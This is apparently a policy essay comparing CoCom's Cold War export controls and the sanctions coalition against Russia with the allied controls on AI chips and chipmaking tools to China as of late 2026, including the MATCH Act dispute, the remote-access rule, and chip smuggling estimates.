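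CoCom had separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. They agreed to ban sales of some of these goods, limit the quantities of others, and watch how buyers used the rest.

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception. CoCom members considered these requests every week, and a single objection was enough to block a request. But the committee couldn't punish a government that ignored its decisions. Wrubel (1989) pointed out in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* that each government also decided which sales to bring to the committee.

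Members turned down only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 turned down in 1977. Yet American firms made nearly half of all requests, often for computers, so Europeans accused Washington of hypocrisy.

### What kept the members in

At first the United States had a great deal of money to offer. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, US aid to Western Europe in 1949 came to $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and the trade had grown to about $2.5 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 provided for ending aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but no president ever ended aid under it. When an ally made such a sale, a CoCom exception gave the president grounds for continuing its aid.

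The embargo list grew from 86 items in late 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958. Members stayed in CoCom but got a much shorter list. Both the aid and the fear of war had receded by 1958, so these figures can't show which had mattered more.

Some members also found CoCom useful for their own purposes. West German officials thought it made Japan more careful about what it sold to Eastern Europe. Japan could cite the list when it wanted to refuse a Chinese or Soviet request without giving offence. French officials complained about CoCom more than most, but even they agreed that the West should not sell weapons to communist countries.

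The Soviet Union had few ways to retaliate. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) puts trade with its bloc at no more than 10% of CoCom members' total trade. The pressure on CoCom came mainly from the members' own exporters and from Washington, which always wanted a longer control list. CoCom's survival is therefore weak evidence that a coalition can withstand an opponent with China's economic power.

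### The pipeline dispute of 1982

In 1981 West European companies were preparing to supply equipment for a 4,650-kilometre pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. CoCom allowed the sale of oil and gas equipment, but the Reagan administration feared that the pipeline would give Moscow money and leverage over Europe.

The compressors that push gas through the pipeline needed turbines with rotors designed by the American company General Electric. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and barred American companies from supplying the pipeline, which stopped General Electric from exporting its rotors (Congressional Research Service, 1982). But the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a Soviet order for 40 rotors of the same design. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American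 companies and foreign firms using American licences, which would have stopped Alsthom too.

European governments wanted Soviet gas because it was cheap and reduced their dependence on Middle Eastern oil. The contracts also supported tens of thousands of jobs when unemployment was close to its highest since the 1930s. The governments resented being asked to give up this business while American farmers sold grain to the Soviet Union, since Reagan had lifted the grain embargo and would not restore it. *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019) counts this American refusal to share the economic burden among the main reasons the pipeline sanctions failed.

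European companies at first prepared to obey Washington, but their governments overruled them. Britain and France ordered their firms to honour the contracts, and France threatened to take over the factory of Dresser-France, an American-owned compressor maker, if it refused. In August a French freighter left Le Havre with three Dresser-France compressors. The United States cut Dresser-France off from American goods and technology, but by then Britain, West Germany and Italy had also told their firms to proceed, according to *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*, a news agency report from Paris. Each government that defied Washington made it safer for others to do the same. The episode also fits the argument by Clayton and colleagues that a government can resist pressure that individual firms would give in to.

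The sanctions would not have achieved much anyway. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) predicted that they would delay the pipeline by about a year, during which the Soviet Union could meet its delivery commitments through existing pipelines.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, saying that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc. President Mitterrand denied that France had joined any such agreement, according to NZPA-Reuter's *France remains apart from gasline accord*. In a parliamentary answer, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, welcomed both the end of the sanctions and the "successful conclusion" of talks in Washington (Hansard, 1982). But the Europeans had kept their contracts, so the outcome looks like an American retreat.

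CoCom survived the dispute and became stricter in those years. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, members agreed to stop granting the Soviet Union exceptions to the general embargo. In early 1982, weeks after Reagan's first pipeline sanctions, they held CoCom's first high-level meeting in 25 years, which the National Academies describe as part of an American effort to revive it. European governments were defending their right to sell goods that CoCom had never banned, so they could oppose Washington over the pipeline without rejecting the embargo they had agreed to.

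### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

CoCom banned the sale of machine tools that could control movement along three or more axes. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four machines that could control nine. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government they were a simpler, permitted model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls and also misdescribed them, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where they could cut smoother and therefore quieter submarine propellers.

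Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet approaches, but Lind and Mastanduno recount that it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar machines in breach of the rules. Martin's contagion effect seems to have worked in reverse here, with one country's lax enforcement weakening another's.

The Soviet Union paid $17.4 million for the four machines. Estimates of what they cost the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, a spread that suggests nobody knew the true figure. Even the lowest estimate is more than 50 times the price of the machines, so a control that blocked almost every such sale could still have failed at its main purpose.

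When the sale became public in 1987, a member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in front of the cameras. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and two executives of the parent company resigned. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Japan also raised the maximum prison term for export violations from one year to five and planned to double its export-control staff to 103, according to *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* (Lachica and Browning, 1988).

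Both houses of Congress voted for trade sanctions on the companies, but the law Reagan signed in August 1988 contained a weaker version. The same law set up a process for removing many controls that only the United States applied (Bown 2023). CoCom's members had already similarly agreed that January to lift controls on less advanced computers and other goods and to spend more on enforcing the rest.

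### Did CoCom last because it was strict or because it was flexible?

Flexibility seems to explain more. Members could shorten the list and win exceptions, and about a dozen times in 30 years a member openly went ahead with a sale that CoCom had refused. A government that disliked part of the embargo could get rid of that part without leaving CoCom. German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom would probably collapse if the United States tried to turn it into a formal organisation.

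But the United States could veto members' exceptions, and it required foreign firms to get its permission before reselling many American goods. Above all, the members agreed on the core of the embargo. The alliance and the committee outlasted the Soviet Union, but the threat had gone, and the members closed CoCom in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has a common list but lets each member decide what to sell.

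It is less clear how much CoCom achieved. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Lind and Mastanduno are more sceptical. They cite a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that electronics controls helped give the United States a two-to-five-year lead, but also American claims that Soviet spies and smugglers had obtained a great deal of restricted technology. In their view, Soviet factories fell behind mainly because central planning gave managers little reason to adopt this technology. If so, the same controls would have been less effective against a more efficient economy.

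### Russia cuts off the gas

The pipeline Reagan tried to block carried gas across Ukraine until the end of 2024. By then, Russia had used Europe's dependence on its gas much as he had feared.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and 37 other countries restricted exports of chips, aircraft parts and many other goods to Russia. According to the German research institute SWP, the size of this coalition surprised both Moscow and Washington, as it included even Switzerland. As in 1982, Washington applied its rules to foreign goods made with American technology, but this time it exempted countries that adopted similar controls. A government that joined could license its own companies, while companies in a country that stayed out had to deal with American officials, so staying out was a less effective way to avoid the rules.

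Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports in 2021. In April 2022 its state-owned exporter, Gazprom, cut off Poland and Bulgaria after they refused to pay in roubles, and it soon did the same to buyers in Finland, the Netherlands and Denmark. In June it reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to Germany, to 40% of capacity and blamed the sanctions for delaying the return of a repaired turbine. It reduced the flow to 20% in July and stopped it around the start of September. Explosions wrecked most of the Nord Stream pipes a few weeks later.

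Cutting off gas in stages let Russia keep a further threat in reserve, but it also gave Europe a summer to fill its gas stores. Poland was a poor first target if Gazprom hoped to split the coalition, because its government was among the most hostile to Russia and had already planned to let its gas contract expire at the end of the year.

The damage was still enormous. European gas prices reached about €340 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, more than ten times their usual level before the crisis. Between September 2021 and early 2023, EU governments set aside more than €500 billion to protect households and firms from high energy prices, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel, or over €1,100 for every EU resident. Russia's cutoff did not cause all of this damage, because prices had begun to soar before the invasion.

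Most governments paid to support their own citizens and companies. Germany announced a €200 billion programme, and poorer members complained that they couldn't match it. But EU countries agreed to try to cut gas use by 15% over the winter, and together they cut it by more than that. They also bought large amounts of liquefied natural gas, which can travel by ship. This hurt some countries outside the coalition, such as Pakistan and Bangladesh, which suffered power cuts after European buyers outbid them.

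Russia's share of the EU's gas imports fell to about 15% in 2023, though it rose to 19% the next year. Gazprom had no pipelines that could take its western Siberian gas to China instead. It lost 629 billion roubles in 2023, its first annual loss in more than 20 years. The same threat against Europe would now carry much less force.

### Twenty-one packages of sanctions

The EU added to its sanctions in packages, on average one every two and a half months, and agreed the 21st in July 2026. All 27 members must consent to each package. Most of the economic sanctions also lapse unless the members unanimously renew them every six months, so any government can threaten to end them.

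Hungary used this power most. In May 2022 it held up a ban on Russian oil for nearly a month, until the EU exempted oil that arrived by pipeline. The European Commission estimated that the ban would still cover about 90% of Russian oil imports by the end of the year, because most of the oil came by sea and Germany and Poland promised to stop using the pipeline. Belgium, which has a large diamond trade, also resisted a ban on Russian diamonds, which took effect only in 2024, and Japan kept buying oil from a Russian project in which Japanese companies had a stake.

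Diplomats hoped that sanctions would become easier to agree after Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left office in 2026. But EU members weakened the 21st package in disputes over Russian fish, visas and an oil price cap, according to Jozwiak, in *EU's 'Swiss Cheese' Russian Sanctions Package Exposes Persistent Divisions*. The Greek news site Enikos (2026) named Greece and Austria among the countries blocking it, and argued that Orbán had served as an "alibi" for the others. Greece withdrew its veto after several days of talks and obtained an exemption for liquefied natural gas (Euronews, *EU agrees new sanctions on Russia as Greece secures LNG exemption*, 2026). The final package still targeted 94 financial institutions, according to i24NEWS's *EU agrees on sanctions package against Russia after Greece drops veto* (2026).

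The EU has also found ways to avoid the veto. In December 2025 it used emergency economic powers to freeze the Russian central bank's assets indefinitely, so that no single member could release them by refusing a renewal. In January 2026 it adopted a ban on Russian gas, to be phased in by late 2027, as a trade and energy law, which needed only a qualified majority. The law passed although Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

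The members were less willing to insure one another against Russian retaliation. Euroclear, a financial company in Brussels, holds most of the frozen assets. When the Commission proposed using them to fund a loan to Ukraine, Belgium demanded that the other members share any losses from lawsuits or Russian reprisals, without limit. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for about $230 billion. The other governments would not give Belgium an unlimited guarantee, so in December 2025 the EU decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead. Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia agreed on condition that they would not have to pay for it.

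### How restricted goods still reached Russia

The coalition stayed together, but Russia found ways around its controls. Russian imports collapsed at first, according to SWP. Then traders began sending goods through Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia, and China replaced many Western suppliers. American officials estimated that China provided about 90% of Russia's imported microelectronics in 2023. The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's spending on imported goods useful on the battlefield was only about 10% lower that year than before the sanctions.

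Russia got less for its money, however. A Bank of Finland study found that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87% between 2021 and 2023, compared with 9% for other customers. If the prices of all Russia's battlefield imports had risen by 87%, a 10% fall in spending would mean that Russia received about half as many goods (0.90 / 1.87 = 0.48). The true reduction was probably smaller, since the two studies cover different goods and not every supplier raised prices so sharply. Even so, spending figures alone understate the controls' effect.

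The United States temporarily reduced the leakage with a December 2023 order that exposed foreign banks to American sanctions for handling such trade. Many Chinese and Turkish banks then delayed or refused Russian payments.

The controls have had some success in making the war more expensive for Russia, but they have failed to end it, and the EU was still adding sanctions more than four years after the invasion. CoCom similarly may have slowed the Soviet armed forces, but they remained a serious threat to NATO.

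### Which conditions mattered?

| | CoCom | Coalition against Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat | Soviet attack; the fear faded in quieter periods | War in Ukraine; felt most strongly near Russia |
| Military alliance | All members were US allies | Mostly US allies, plus neutral countries |
| Burden sharing | Large US aid until the mid-1950s | Mostly national subsidies, some joint borrowing |
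| Flexibility | Shrinking lists, about 1,000 exceptions a year in the mid-1970s | Exemptions for particular countries and goods |
| Leadership | United States | United States at first, later more the EU |
| Opponent's power to retaliate | Small | Large at first, mainly through gas |

Both coalitions had an obvious enemy, a core of American allies and strong American leadership at the start, so comparing them can't show whether a coalition needs all of these or only one. Changes within each coalition offer some clues.

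Perceived threat is the best-supported explanation for why alliances kept their controls in place. CoCom's controls expanded during the Korean War, tightened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and ended after the Soviet Union collapsed. The coalition against Russia formed within days of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although the seizure of Crimea in 2014 had led to much milder sanctions. A formal military alliance seems less important, since neutral Austria, Ireland and Switzerland joined the coalition, while NATO members Hungary and Greece were among the countries that held up sanctions.

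American leadership may matter most when an alliance first imposes controls. In July 2025 the EU and Britain lowered their price cap on Russian oil without the United States, and the EU kept adopting new sanctions packages. But the EU has a common executive, a court and a habit of bargaining that CoCom never had. A looser coalition might not have kept going without the United States.

Neither case is strong evidence that members must compensate one another. CoCom lasted almost 40 years after American aid began to decline, and most EU countries paid their own energy costs. But these were rich states that could afford it, and the Euroclear dispute shows that a member may refuse to take a further risk if the others won't share it.

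Flexibility helped CoCom and the EU coalition survive, but it can't be enough on its own. The EU's airline charge and the global minimum tax also survived, but only after compromises that removed much of their value. CoCom and the EU coalition gave up less of what mattered to them, probably because their members feared the country they were restricting and had less reason to please it. The pressure on the airline charge and the minimum tax came from governments that supporters of those rules regarded as partners.

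An AI regime would have only some of these advantages. The countries that supply chips and chipmaking tools do not all fear China as they once feared the Soviet Union, and they trade with China far more than they did with the Soviet Union. Members of an agreement that included China and the United States would have no common enemy, so they would have to fear the technology itself. Governments tightened the older controls after wars and scandals that everyone could see. They might not take AI risks as seriously until after an accident, which could be too late.

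Smuggling might weaken an AI rule less than exemptions would. A few smuggled chips are not enough for one of the largest training runs, and a rule meant only to buy time could still be useful even if more chips got through. The two- to five-year lead that CoCom may have helped preserve would cover several generations of AI models.

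## Are the allied controls on AI chips holding?

Unlike CoCom's controls, the present controls on AI chips have no committee that agrees a common list. The three governments that run the main controls, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, have never published what they promised one another. None of the three had dropped its controls by early December 2026, but the Netherlands was opposing an American bill that would let Washington overrule Dutch export policy, and the European Union had sided with the Dutch.

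### From American controls to allied ones

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to send China the best AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, so American engineers had to stop servicing machines there. China could still buy many of the same kinds of tools from ASML in the Netherlands and from Japanese companies. An American official admitted at the time that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

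The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in late January 2023. Japan's controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, and neither government named China as the target. In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) attributes the understanding to patient diplomacy, long technical consultations and goodwill from joint sanctions on Russia. Kilcrease, who had argued for this kind of cooperation, also notes that the allies never matched every part of the American controls.

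| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | October 2022 | September 2023 | July 2023 |
| Main items | AI chips, chipmaking tools, later high-bandwidth memory | Advanced lithography and deposition machines | 23 types of chipmaking tool |
| Work by citizens in advanced Chinese chip factories | Needs a licence | No equivalent rule | No equivalent rule |
| List of restricted Chinese chip firms | Yes | No | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
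| Authority over goods made abroad | Broad | No equivalent | No equivalent |

The delay gave Chinese chipmakers most of a year to stock up on machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. Stockpiling explains only part of the rise, because ASML was also filling old orders and customers elsewhere were buying less.

The legal gaps are harder to close. Both allies can add machines to their control lists. The Netherlands did so under a clause in EU law that lets member states act for public security, and Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law. But the EU has no general list of restricted buyers, so Dutch officials have few tools short of sanctions to stop one Chinese company from buying an older machine that other customers may buy. CSIS concludes that missing powers explain only part of the difference and that allies' willingness to act also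 matters.

In 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments both imposed export controls on items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom and includes Russia. This is evidence against Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter's claim, in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, that the two governments cannot do so.

South Korea and Taiwan matter as much as the Netherlands and Japan, because they make the memory and the processors. Taiwan moved closer to the American position in June 2025, when it put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, on its own list of restricted buyers. South Korea has published no comparable controls, and China and Hong Kong buy about half of its chip exports. SK Hynix and Samsung follow American law when they withhold high-bandwidth memory from China. They also need American approval to bring chipmaking tools into their Chinese factories, and the United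 States moved that approval to a yearly basis at the end of 2025. South Korea therefore contributes a great deal to the controls without having adopted them, and could tell China that the decision was not its own.

### How Washington claims authority over foreign goods

American export law ordinarily covers goods that leave the United States and foreign goods with enough American content. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment is a product of American technology.

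Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI processor and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. No American company takes part in the sale, but TSMC uses American machines to etch and inspect its wafers. The processor therefore counts as a direct product of American technology, and TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it. If TSMC delivered it without one, the US government could cut off TSMC's access to those machines.

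In December 2024 the United States extended its authority to more foreign-made items, including chipmaking tools, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor* (2024). A foreign tool now fell under American law if it contained any American chip, and a chip made with American machines counted as American. CSIS reads that definition as covering practically every chip in the world.

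However, Washington exempted tools from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries, though not South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption resembled the one for partners in the 2022 controls on Russia. It also gives exempted countries less reason to drop their own controls. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, so if the Netherlands dropped its controls, Washington could end the exemption and ASML would gain little.

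### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties want to make that threat explicit. In April 2026 they introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which would give the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking countries 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. The Senate sponsors say that if those countries didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act over ASML chip tool*). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says only that the department could do this. If the power is optional, an administration in the middle of trade talks with Beijing might not use it.

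The deadline is short. Even though Japan and the Netherlands had both wanted a deal, Japan took almost six months after the January 2023 understanding to bring its controls into force, and the Netherlands took about seven.

The bill is mainly about deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the generation before the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that ASML has never shipped to China. The Netherlands already restricts some DUV models. The bill would cover more, and would also affect the Japanese makers Nikon and Canon. It would end maintenance, software updates and spare parts for machines that Chinese factories already own, more than 300 of which are thought to be running. These machines need regular upkeep, so a servicing ban could reduce what a factory already produces, whereas a sales ban limits only what it can add.

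The usual estimate is that ASML would lose $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in servicing revenue, but IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in total sales to China is at risk. That $9 billion is about 0.7% of Dutch national income, though some of it goes to foreign suppliers such as the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf. Benson and Linafelter put China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at 27%, while Stanciuc reports nearly a third. Stanciuc's figure probably leaves out servicing.

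The MATCH Act had not become law by early December. Its supporters could try to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it was still unclear whether the final version of that bill would include it. The House of Representatives approved its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House version with a Senate committee's text.

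### What the Dutch and the EU object to

The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June and became more outspoken in November. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen repeated the point in Beijing on 25 November, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026). He may also have wanted to assure his hosts that the Netherlands had chosen its controls itself.

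EU trade ministers discussed the dispute on 30 November at a meeting that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, joined by video. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," said the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, who offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing". Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in a quarrel between allies, but The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) also led with Šefčovič's demand for agreement.

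Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami. President Macron, speaking beside him in Paris, said Europe must show solidarity with a member under economic pressure. Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, noted that Macron did not name Washington. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that the EU was already considering a response. So the United States could face retaliation from its partners for trying to tighten their joint controls.

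Šefčovič also insisted that European controls were "effective" and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). He may be right about smuggling, but the bill's sponsors complain mostly about legal sales. China bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. Chinese engineers can expose each wafer several times to print finer patterns than the machines produce in one pass. This costs more and ruins more chips, but it allows Huawei to make its Ascend AI processors.

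The sponsors therefore see these machines as the best remaining chokepoint. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that China could not make its own chips without the tools covered by the bill, and probably would not be able to for years. John Moolenaar, another sponsor, told a Dutch newspaper that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. The sponsors also have a commercial argument, because American toolmakers have been losing Chinese business since 2022, some of it to foreign competitors.

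ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, replies that further limits would only make Chinese companies build their own tools faster. ASML has billions of dollars at stake, and China is already trying hard to replace foreign tools. Benson and Linafelter note that since December 2025 Beijing has told chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment at home, although Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs. A cutoff could still speed up that effort by giving Chinese engineers a reason to dismantle and copy the scanners they have. Benson and Linafelter also warn that it could reduce output at two large Chinese memory makers that depend on ASML, which would worsen a worldwide shortage that had already raised memory prices by about 90% in early 2026.

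### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally train AI models on Nvidia's best chips by renting them in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand. The Commerce Department had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

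On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule against this practice. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. To find a chip's figure, multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 15,832, so the threshold is

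*12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.*

It would take 758 H100s about a year, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes serious risk. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of about the same speed to train its V3 model in 2024. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips for research and smaller models without triggering the licensing rule. Operators can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer over several sites, because linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

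The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A Malaysian cloud company must therefore wait for a licence that a nearby American competitor doesn't need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. None of the five countries controls a major chokepoint, so coercing them is less risky for Washington than coercing the Netherlands.

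China's commerce ministry responded the next day: "If the US persists, China will take countermeasures" (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

By early December, China had taken no publicly known countermeasure. It left its mineral ban suspended, and on 4 December People's Daily Online repeated the foreign ministry's warning without naming any step Beijing had taken. China may be waiting for the trade truce to expire in January or for the first data centres to lose Chinese customers in February. It could also be quietly slowing export licences, which would take months to show in trade figures.

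### Chinese retaliation against the allies

Before the Dutch controls existed, China's ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, threatened that joining the American controls "will not be without consequences". Within days of the Dutch rules, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. In 2024 Chinese officials reportedly warned Japan of severe retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools, and Toyota worried about losing access to minerals.

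These threats have not undone any published control. The Netherlands extended its licensing to two more ASML models in September 2024 and to some measuring and inspection equipment the following April. Japan has kept its controls despite far more damaging Chinese restrictions on mineral supplies, though China imposed those restrictions over Taiwan and has not offered to lift them in return for chipmaking tools.

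The threats may have prevented controls that were never publicly proposed. If a Japanese official had decided against a servicing ban after hearing from Toyota, there would be no public record of it. Both allies have been slower to restrict servicing than new machines, even though Washington has pressed them on servicing for years, which is at least suggestive.

### American pressure on the allies

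Much of the allies' alignment with US controls came from American pressure. ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China fell through in 2019 because the US government pressed the Dutch government to block it. The December 2024 exemption gave the allies another reason to keep strict controls of their own. This fits Drezner's argument that allies concede more readily than rivals.

But the pressure is growing, and the goodwill that Kilcrease described is shrinking. Benson and Linafelter point to American tariffs on Europe and threats against the territory of a NATO ally. They add that the Commerce Department has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals and has cut back its contacts with foreign governments. Those experts are needed to negotiate a technical agreement on which spare parts to withhold.

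The Dutch government can now tell parliament and Beijing that it examined each machine and decided for itself. If the MATCH Act made it copy an American list within 150 days, it would lose that defence and be exposed to Chinese retaliation for a decision it had not made. ASML might also face China's new laws against complying with foreign restrictions.

American pressure has so far split the allies more openly than Chinese retaliation has. EU trade ministers gathered to complain about the MATCH Act, which they did not do over the original controls of 2023. Chinese retaliation has done more economic damage, but it has given Europeans and Japanese a reason to want common defences.

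### What the Nvidia sales did to the argument

The allies can also see that Washington has made exceptions for its own companies. It lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25% share of the sales, which would come to about $600 million for the quarter to October 2026. IO+ reports that Dutch critics resent such exemptions while Washington cites national security to restrict ASML. Europeans made the same complaint about American grain sales during the 1982 pipeline dispute.

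The difference may be strategic. If China can buy good American chips but not the tools to make its own, it stays dependent on the United States. But ASML would bear the cost of that strategy, while Nvidia and the US Treasury would collect the income. Martin's research on sanctions suggests that partners join when the leading state accepts heavy costs itself, and the H200 sales make it harder for partners to see the United States doing so.

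Earlier American controls did cost Nvidia billions of dollars in Chinese sales, and American toolmakers gave up business that ASML kept. No allied government has publicly loosened a control because of the H200 sales, and the Dutch statements of November and December are about sovereignty, not Nvidia. The sales seem to have weakened Washington's case for asking more of its allies, but they don't yet seem to have led allies to drop the controls they had already agreed to.

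### Have the controls worked?

Members will tolerate retaliation more readily if the controls achieve something. The controls have a mixed record, and stockpiling and slow rule-making account for many of the failures. CSIS reports that DeepSeek trained a leading model released in May 2024 on Nvidia chips it had reportedly bought before the first controls in October 2022. It trained the better R1 on the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with those controls and could legally sell to China until October 2023. Huawei also used an intermediary to have TSMC make perhaps two million AI processors for it before TSMC discovered the scheme in 2024.

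Smugglers have brought a large number of AI chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, Kilcrease's think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. By comparison, Microsoft bought about 485,000 of Nvidia's leading chips that year. Smuggling on this scale could supply several big training runs but not a whole industry.

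The gap in computing power between the United States and China suggests that the controls limit how much China has. In the spring of 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The database covered at most a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide their machines. American companies also spend far more on data centres, so the controls don't explain the whole gap. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip restrictions held his company back more than a lack of money did. In June 2025 an American official estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

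Chinese models have stayed closer to American ones than this gap in chips would suggest. Engineers can partly make up for scarce hardware by training more efficiently and learning from the published work of richer competitors. A government that joined the controls to limit how many large models China could train and run at once has therefore got more of what it wanted than one that joined to keep dangerous capabilities out of China altogether.

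The oldest control, the Dutch block in 2019 on the sale of ASML's EUV machines to China, may have achieved the most. Chinese factories still have none of these machines, so Huawei depends on the wasteful method of repeated exposures. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The Netherlands has no equivalent of the American rule that would restrict their work. The prototype had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If they are right, the Dutch block will have kept China's chipmakers a generation behind for about a decade.

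## Can countries protect one another from economic coercion?

Five EU governments backed the Netherlands against the MATCH Act in November 2026. Diplomatic support is easy for a partner to give compared with sharing economic damage. The countries that China has punished since 2010 mostly had to bear the damage themselves.

| | What angered Beijing | What China restricted | Economic help from partners |
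|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2010–2016 | A Nobel prize for a Chinese dissident | Salmon, trade talks, official contacts | Almost none |
| South Korea, 2016–2017 | An American missile defence system | Group tours, Lotte's shops, entertainment | Almost none |
| Australia, 2020–2024 | A call for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 | Barley, wine, coal, beef, cotton, timber, lobster | Support in two trade cases |
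| Lithuania, since 2021 | An office named after Taiwan | Most Lithuanian goods, and foreign goods with Lithuanian parts | An EU trade case; credit from Taiwan and the United States |

### Four countries that faced China largely alone

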